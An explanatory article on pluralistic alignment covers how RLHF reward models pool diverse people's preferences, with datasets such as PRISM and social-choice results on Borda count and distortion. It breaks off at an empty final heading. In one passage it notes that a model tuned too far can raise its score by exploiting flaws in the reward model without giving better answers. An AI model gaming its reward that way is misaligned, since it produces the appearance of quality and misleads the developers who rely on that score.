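# Aligning one AI model to many people, and the gap between what they say they want and what they want

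## What does it mean to align one model to many people?

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It aims to build a model that serves people who want different things, instead of one that serves an average of their preferences. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. In one proposed approach, everyone uses the same model, but its answers depend on the person or group it is answering.

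Suppose two residents of a city ask an assistant whether the city should expand its car-free streets. Ruth has trouble walking and wants an answer that begins with who could still reach the shops and the clinic. Dennis cycles to work and wants the evidence on traffic and air quality. No single reply suits them both. Dennis has also written in his settings that he likes short answers, but whenever the assistant offers him two replies, he picks the longer one.

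There are two separate problems here. The first is that Ruth and Dennis want different things, which a model could handle if it knew enough about who was asking. The second is that Dennis's own preferences conflict, so even a model that could tell him from Ruth perfectly would still not know how long to make his answer.

Dennis is invented, and probably not a typical user. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to replies from 21 language models. Longer replies earned higher ratings overall. But participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, so their stated preferences and their ratings at least agreed in direction.

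### How a model learns from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on example answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that these examples are not enough because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore also use preference fine-tuning, which trains the model on people's comparisons of answers. Its standard form is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

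Aligning one model to many people begins with comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers that Chen and colleagues used. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

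Developers next fit a reward model to many such judgements. They take a language model, remove its output layer and put in its place one that produces a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. They then adjust it so that the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

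Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far can score higher by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same formula.

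The assumption of a shared preference enters with r. The score depends on the prompt and the answer, and nothing in the formula stands for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, this amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If Ruth and Dennis mark opposite answers as better, the fitting procedure can only treat their disagreement as random variation around a score they have in common. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this treats human variation as noise when it is in fact signal, and that models end up fitted to an "average" human preference. (What exactly the averaging does to minorities is a mathematical question with results of its own.)

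A common fix is to add a number for each annotator that measures how reliably their choices follow the scores. This lets the formula represent Dennis as a more careless judge than Ruth, but it still can't represent him as a person who wants something different.

### Three forms of pluralism

If an average is the wrong target, Sorensen and colleagues define three alternatives: Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, uses the car-free streets question to illustrate how they differ. It gives three possible positions on the question: expand the streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access.

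A model with Overton pluralism would give Ruth and Dennis the same reply, setting out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers fall within that range, and deciding badly produces false balance. The reply must also be long enough to hold several answers, which doesn't suit people who have asked for brevity. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to answer this way, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a base model, a set of community-specific models and a further model to merge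 their outputs.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of a population would expand the streets broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions and 20% would keep current access. Asked many times, the model would give the three answers in those proportions. A researcher needs this to try out a survey on simulated respondents, but a person with a question would get one of the answers at random. Ruth would have a one in five chance of hearing "keep current access", whatever her circumstances. Distributional pluralism also requires specifying the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

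A model can match a population's overall views perfectly and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall 50% exactly, but misrepresents both groups.

Steerable pluralism gives the model a condition along with the question, and the answer must faithfully reflect that condition. The condition may be a culture, a school of thought, a particular value or several of these at once. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the condition is to put access for people with limited mobility first, and a good reply explains that priority and follows it through. Ruth might get that reply, and Dennis would get a different one from the same model under another condition.

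Aligning one model to each person or group separately therefore calls for steerable pluralism, which makes the model's answer depend on who is asking. The definition allows the model to be steered to a single person. Overton and distributional pluralism instead describe how a model should treat a whole population, regardless of who is asking.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026), which applies the idea to organisations with different decision policies, takes "faithfully" to mean that the model adopts the policy itself and does more than imitate its outputs. In one domain of that study, models were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed widely in how closely their decision process matched the policy, so counting correct answers would have missed the difference. Similarly, a model might have learned that people who walk with difficulty tend to oppose car-free streets,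 and argue that side to Ruth, when she would welcome the streets if taxis could still enter. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes invite stereotyping and flatten the people they are supposed to represent. They add that someone must also decide which conditions a model should refuse, and give hate speech as an example.

Research has not covered the three targets evenly. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a pluralistic aim and a real human population to check it against. Some papers included more than one combination of aim and population, which gave 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton.

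### How this differs from ordinary personalisation

An assistant that remembers Dennis's job and formatting preferences also gives him different answers than it gives Ruth. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) lists personal memory stores among the features that already let users tailor a model. This raises the question of whether steerable pluralism is just another name for personalization.

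Personalisation and pluralistic alignment often use the same techniques. Sorensen and colleagues list customisation as an important application of steerable pluralism, and their ways to steer a model include user embeddings, short lists of learned numbers that each represent one person's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two more firmly. For them, personalisation is about whether a response is right for a particular individual, while pluralistic alignment is about how a model represents many people's preferences or keeps them available. They therefore treat modelling individuals as a related but separate field.

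Personalisation and steerable pluralism differ in what counts as failure. A personalised assistant succeeds with Dennis if he is satisfied, and its maker can report a high average score even if it serves people like Ruth badly, provided there are few of them. A claim of steerable pluralism fails in that case, because it covers all the people or groups the model is supposed to be steerable towards. Satisfaction is also the wrong measure of faithfulness. If Dennis asks how a disabled residents' group would see the plan, a faithful answer may annoy him. Aligning one model to each person therefore uses the methods of personalisation but needs stronger evidence of success, because the model has to get the differences between people right, including those that few users would notice or reward.

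### Stated, revealed and actual preferences

All of this assumes that Dennis has a single preference for the model to adopt, but his settings and his choices disagree. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which are what people say they want in a survey, setting or written instruction, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices, ratings or behaviour imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing their stated principles with their decisions. It notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses, while behaviour has to deal with context and trade-offs.

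The term "revealed preference" goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. He wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A. To be consistent, she should then never buy B when she can afford A, unless her preferences change. An economist who sees enough such choices can work out how she ranks the baskets without asking her.

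RLHF works in much the same way. An annotator's choice between two answers corresponds to the purchase, and the reward model corresponds to the reconstructed ranking. Custom instructions, by contrast, collect stated preferences. An assistant that has undergone preference fine-tuning and also receives its user's custom instructions uses both kinds of evidence.

An actual preference is what a person would endorse if informed and reflecting, which is different from both kinds. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses the term "normative preferences" for something very close to this, the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. According to the paper, economists nearly always assume that revealed and normative preferences coincide. That assumption is sometimes harmless, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The paper lists five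 circumstances that make the assumption risky: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

Their evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining the company. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan after six months. Employees could join or stay out under either rule. If enrolment simply showed what they wanted, changing the default should have made little difference, but it raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points within each firm. By the same reasoning, a developer learns very little about how long a user wants responses to be if the user never changes the assistant's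 length setting.

Active choices can mislead too. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives future well-being half the weight of present well-being. An investment takes away 4 units of well-being and adds 6 one period later. In advance, both amounts lie in the future, so the plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and the person would commit to it. When the day comes, the loss is immediate and counts in full, so the plan is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and the person backs out. The two choices contradict each other. We can't tell from behaviour alone which one reflects the person's interests, so we need a further judgement about which to give weight to.

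People may also sometimes have no definite preference to find. Chen and colleagues cite a long-standing finding from psychology that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Dennis may have had no settled view about length until he had to choose a setting, and then formed a different view when he saw two replies. Or he may really want short answers but be swayed by how thorough the longer one looks. Or he may have found that short answers leave out what he needs, and never changed the setting. The right length for his next answer depends on which explanation is true, but his clicks would look the same in all three cases.

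## How much do people differ in what they want from AI?

If almost everyone wanted the same things from an assistant, a model aligned to their average preferences would suit almost everyone, and adapting it to each person would help little. Several research teams have measured how much people differ, and their results depend a good deal on how they asked the question and which answers they offered.

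### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, the public dataset of ratings mentioned earlier. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first completed a survey of their stated preferences. They wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave, and used sliders to rate how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They also described their own values and gave details such as their age, religion and education.

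Of these people, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject on which people around them disagree. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Each rating is linked to the participant's survey, and Chen and colleagues used this link to compare people's survey answers with their ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to PRISM participants two years later.

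The American and British groups in PRISM roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but all the participants are English-speaking online workers. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% of participants are white and over 40% come from the United States or Britain. The models date from late 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, so PRISM's rankings of them are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so it is hard to tell who prefers long answers.

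PRISM is still useful as a record of disagreement. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of the times it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but the model still lost more often than it won. Rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among African participants, and Llama 2 7B was seven places lower among Asian participants.

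Some of this variation comes from the prompts and from chance, rather than from disagreement about what makes a good answer. A model can do well on one prompt and badly on the next, and people in different places asked about different things. Taking random samples of 100 participants was also enough to reshuffle the top ten models. To hold the subject constant, Kirk and colleagues looked for nearly identical prompts from different people. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists. Even in such cases, people's preferences still differed.

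### What participants asked for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that all 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary model. One researcher read each response, which averaged 40 words, and recorded which values from a fixed list it asked for or rejected. Truthfulness came first, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%), and safety from harm (21%).

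These percentages are approximate. A second person independently coded a tenth of the responses, and the two coders agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Truthfulness leads by enough that it would probably still rank first with a different coder, but the order of the values just behind it could easily change.

Half of the participants didn't mention truth when answering the open question, but on the sliders the same group gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and they may not mention something they take for granted. Participants were divided on other points. The importance of a model aligning with their values averaged 54, with scores spread widely on both sides.

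Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to set out every side so they could judge for themselves. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review. Still others wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. On a disputed question, a model that follows expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and look censored to others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe one participant who asked about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

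Participants disagreed about how human a model should seem. Of the 229 people who raised the subject, 131 wanted human-like behaviour, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed views. Some wanted warmth and emotional support, while others found the idea creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. Participants also disagreed about guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse or soften some answers. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 106 were in favour, 38 against and 18 undecided.

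Many wishes came with conditions. One participant wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others made exceptions for children or for storytelling. The survey invited people to describe different behaviour for different situations, so it probably produced more conditions than people would have offered unprompted. The conditions still matter for training, because if the participant quoted above prefers a formal answer one day and a chatty one the next, the two choices look inconsistent unless the data also record what the participant had asked for each time.

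Answers varied even more when the question was broader. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, had an AI interviewer ask 80,508 of its users about their hopes. Only 18.8% were classed under the most common aim, doing better and more meaningful work. The participants were volunteers, and Anthropic put each of them in a single category even if they had several aims. They were also describing hopes for their lives, and two people who both hope for more free time may still want very different answers from an assistant.

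### How groups rate the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues gave everyone answers from one pool, so that people wouldn't choose different subjects. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, so that some would be offensive.

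Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the answers' emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated it 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression that separates the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country, and they are differences in odds, not in points on the five-point scale. When the researchers compared gender, age, politics and ethnicity against each of the five qualities, they found clear effects in 7 of the 20 pairings.

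All the prompts were about gender, so some of these differences may be larger than they would be for everyday requests. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites evidence that personal characteristics affect ratings most when the text is about the rater's own group, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic content.

People within each group disagreed a great deal too. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and across all the groups it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. If gender explained most of the disagreement, women should have agreed with each other much more.

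The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In both emotional awareness comparisons, the group that had rated the original answers lower produced the higher-scoring models.

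These effects are consistent but small. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. How the researchers handled disagreement also mattered more than the raters' gender. When they replaced the individual ratings with a majority vote, the reduction fell to 0.158.

Other characteristics may matter more when people judge whole conversations. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two models side by side, on any subject, and chose the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those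 aged 55 and over. But the differences between groups did not reverse the ranking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with a clear lead.

### Views that the models never offer

A choice between answers can only reveal preferences about how those answers differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, everyone has to choose one of them, and the data won't show that anyone wanted something else.

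To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues first measured what people would choose from a wider range of answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's default reply. For most requests, the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balance between them.

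The researchers used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from tradition and religion to secular reasoning, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales.

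Part of that spread is probably due to chance. About 14 of the 20 requests tested these two scales, roughly seven each, and someone picking at random seven times would often end up some way from the middle. People's lasting preferences therefore differ less than the spread suggests, though the study does not show how much less.

The models varied much less than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, and in English nearly all of the answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41% of the human scores fell in that region. When one model gave four answers, the set included a traditional answer just 15% of the time and an answer that stressed security 30% of the time. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help, because the wording could change while the values stayed the same.

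To fix this, the researchers ask a model for all four answers at once and tell it that the answers should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers already, but rarely did so by default.

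The researchers also tested whether a model could learn a given set of values from each kind of data. For PRISM's prompts, an AI judge picked whichever candidate answer was closer to the chosen value. Models fine-tuned on picks from PRISM's original answers beat the untuned models on that value only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on picks from the varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because an AI judge replaced human raters, the test shows what models can learn from the candidate answers but doesn't measure people's actual preferences. It still suggests that PRISM understates how much its participants differ, because the answers from its 21 models were too similar to reveal their disagreements.

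Zhang and colleagues used their method to build a new dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see how opinions divide. The typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so a model has more data to learn from about each person.

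### Differences between groups and within them

Five countries are still few, and paying people to rate answers in every country would be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues instead started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. The resulting dataset, PLURAL, has about 500,000 examples based on 100 people from each of 20 countries, and the same method could cover all 92. The drawback is that none of these people rated an AI's answer.

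The underlying survey shows strong national patterns. Using the answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a simple statistical model identified a person's country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many small differences between countries can make a nationality this easy to recognise, even when people within each country disagree about nearly everything. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% in another do. Knowing which of the two countries someone is from then explains only 4% of the variation in their answers. But given 41 unrelated statements of this kind, we could guess a person's country correctly about 90% of the time by counting how many they agreed with.

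Americans' worry about AI taking jobs also varies more within each party than between the parties. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had this worry, so about a third of each party did not. The survey covered hopes and fears, and party could matter more when people judge an assistant's answer on abortion or immigration.

None of these studies divides the total variation into a share between groups and a share within them. The most direct comparison comes from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), in which a language model turns a person's past ratings into a short written summary of their values. These summaries were more informative than demographic details for predicting the person's other ratings, and they kept at least 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. Grouping people by their summaries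 also explained more of the disagreement than grouping them by the most informative demographic characteristics.

Group membership is therefore a weak guide to what a person wants. A model could predict what Ruth wants slightly better from her age, politics and ethnicity than from no information about her, but a few answers she had already rated would probably help more.

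## What is lost when one reward is fitted to everyone?

Developers train a pooled model on everyone's comparisons, without identifying who made each one. Small examples with made-up numbers show what the shared score for each answer measures, and what happens when a developer tunes a language model on that score.

### How a 62% preference becomes 99% of answers

The examples use the Bradley–Terry model (also called Bradley–Terry–Luce), in which a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r(x) is the score, or reward, of answer x.

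Suppose an assistant can give a short or a long answer. Among its users, 60% prefer the short one with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer it with probability 0.2. If everyone judges equally often, the short answer wins this share of the comparisons:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Let d be the reward of the short answer minus that of the long one. Fitting the reward model means choosing the d that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the d that maximises

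0.62 ln σ(d) + 0.38 ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression is 0.62 − σ(d), so the maximum lies where σ(d) = 0.62. That gives d = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49.

Nobody in the example has this preference. Fitting the two groups separately would give reward differences of 2.20 and −1.39, so both groups care about length much more than the pooled figure suggests. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the person such a reward represents as a "mythical" user.

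Tuning the language model then turns this mild preference into a nearly fixed rule. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the probability after tuning. The developer looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets how heavily that counts. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This means that r(y) − λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives the optimal policy:

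π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we divide the formula for the short answer by the formula for the long one. If the starting model gives both equally often and λ is 0.1, then

π*(short) / π*(long) = exp(0.49 / 0.1) ≈ 134

The tuned model therefore gives the short answer about 99% of the time. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that errors that look minor in the reward can grow like this once a developer optimises against it.

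A weaker pull towards the reward would soften the result. With λ = 1, the same formula gives the short answer 62% of the time, matching the comparisons. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a penalty designed to produce this kind of match in general. But matching the population's frequencies doesn't give each person the right answer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat the problem as a game in which the model picks an answer and a randomly drawn user judges it. Applied to this example, their reasoning gives the following chances that a user prefers the answer they receive to the alternative:

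| What the model does | The 60% group | The 40% group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the short answer | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Gives the short answer 62% of the time | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| Gives each group its usual favourite | 90% | 80% | 86% |

Matching the frequencies hurts the majority more than it helps the minority, so the overall figure falls. Barreto and colleagues prove that choosing after learning who the user is never does worse on average than choosing before, provided the model knows that user's preferences.

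If the model must always give everyone the same answer, though, the short one is the right choice here, because the two groups' reward differences average 0.76 in its favour. Pooling yields the best single answer, so the loss comes from giving both groups the same one.

### How strong preferences disappear

Pooling can also pick the wrong single answer. Suppose 60% of users value x over y by 3 units, and 40% value y over x by 10. The first group chooses x with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.953, and the second with probability σ(−10) ≈ 0.00005. Together they choose x about 57% of the time, which gives x a pooled reward lead of about 0.29. With an even start and λ = 0.1 again, the tuned model would give x about 95% of the time. Yet the average difference in utility, the value people get from an answer, is

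0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2

so y is the better answer on average, and by a wide margin.

The strength of the minority's preference is lost because people who already choose y almost every time can't choose it much more often. If the minority had preferred y by only 3 units instead of 10, x would have won 59% of the comparisons instead of 57%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete case. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users then get slightly better answers, but some poorer students miss information they need to pay for college. Income is an example of what the paper calls hidden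 context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The example above shows why. If every user preferred x by only 0.29 units, x would also win 57% of the time, so the data could not distinguish that population from the divided one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with its reward.

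All this assumes that one person's units can be compared with another's, which is debatable. The Bradley–Terry model infers how much people care from how consistently they choose. The 40% might pick y so reliably because they read carefully, or because the difference is easy to see. Even if they do care more, Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

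### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with more than two answers, a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted rate, the answer that wins most often, averaged over its opponents, gets the highest reward.

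*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

Red is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalises divisive ones, and that critics have long complained that this favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. They win only 50.3% of their comparisons,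 but if a developer tuned hard enough on the Borda count, most users would get a length that few of them like much.

The result also depends on which other answers were available. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green, which everyone ranks below red, makes red the winner. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that the number of copies can shift the learned rewards even though it reflects how someone sampled the answers, not what people want. Shirali and colleagues examined political groups' answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and found that changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. This matters more if, as Zhang and colleagues found, the answers that models offer for comparison lean heavily towards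 one set of values.

Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely ranked red last, red would drop to 4 points and blue would win with 6.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Blue would then win, but the data would no longer show that two people had voted against it. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses, no reward can represent such a cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself.

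The Borda theorem applies to an ideal reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise from a sparse sample of comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda always respects unanimity, which means that an answer everyone prefers to another ranks above it. But reward models that score answers as a weighted sum of fixed features can't reproduce Borda in general, so developers can't assume these models keep that guarantee.

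### How large the loss can be

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a minimum loss for a group whose preferences stand apart. They compare the model tuned on the pooled reward with the one that would be best for the group, and score both by the group's own reward. The shortfall is at least

C × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C combines constants that depend on the reward model and the tuning penalty. With two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' preference probabilities. In the first example, ε is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so ε × (1 − η) is 0.42 for the minority and 0.28 for the majority. These equal the distances between the pooled rate of 0.62 and each group's own rate. The smaller group loses more because it has less weight in the average.

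Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, because a single reward can't bring the shortfall to zero for such a group. The shortfall could still be small, since C may be very small. With more than two groups, the bound covers only a group that differs from some other group more than all the rest do.

Another experiment, on film reviews, used a constructed majority that cared about positive sentiment but not length, and a minority that cared about concision but not sentiment. The tuned model wrote very positive text but completely ignored concision. A short positive review would have pleased both groups, so pooling their preferences failed here even though neither group had to give anything up.

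Gölz and colleagues ask the more modest question of whether the tuned model does well on average. They define distortion as the highest average utility a single model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. A method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably their choices follow those utilities. At β = 5, a person picks an ideal answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time.

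If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. The proof builds a population in which strong feeling leaves no trace. At β = 5, let about 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The special answer then wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Its average utility is about two and a half times as high as theirs, but the data look like coin flips, so any method is reduced to guessing.

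RLHF can do worse than this floor. Without a KL limit, its worst-case distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, which is twice the floor, and at most the square of the floor. With a KL limit, distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the case Gölz and colleagues construct, annotators mostly compare two uncommon answers with a third, so the reward model learns little about how those two compare. The starting model hardly ever gives the third answer, and the KL limit prevents the tuned model from giving it much more often. The choice is then between the other two answers, whose relative scores are the least reliable. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can fail this badly when annotators compare answers that the starting model normally gives.

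Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, does reach the floor. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. But everyone still gets the same mix. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that a model that receives each user's group memberships can achieve the same guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. If membership reveals nothing about what people want, the worst case is no better than before. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

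### The case for pooling

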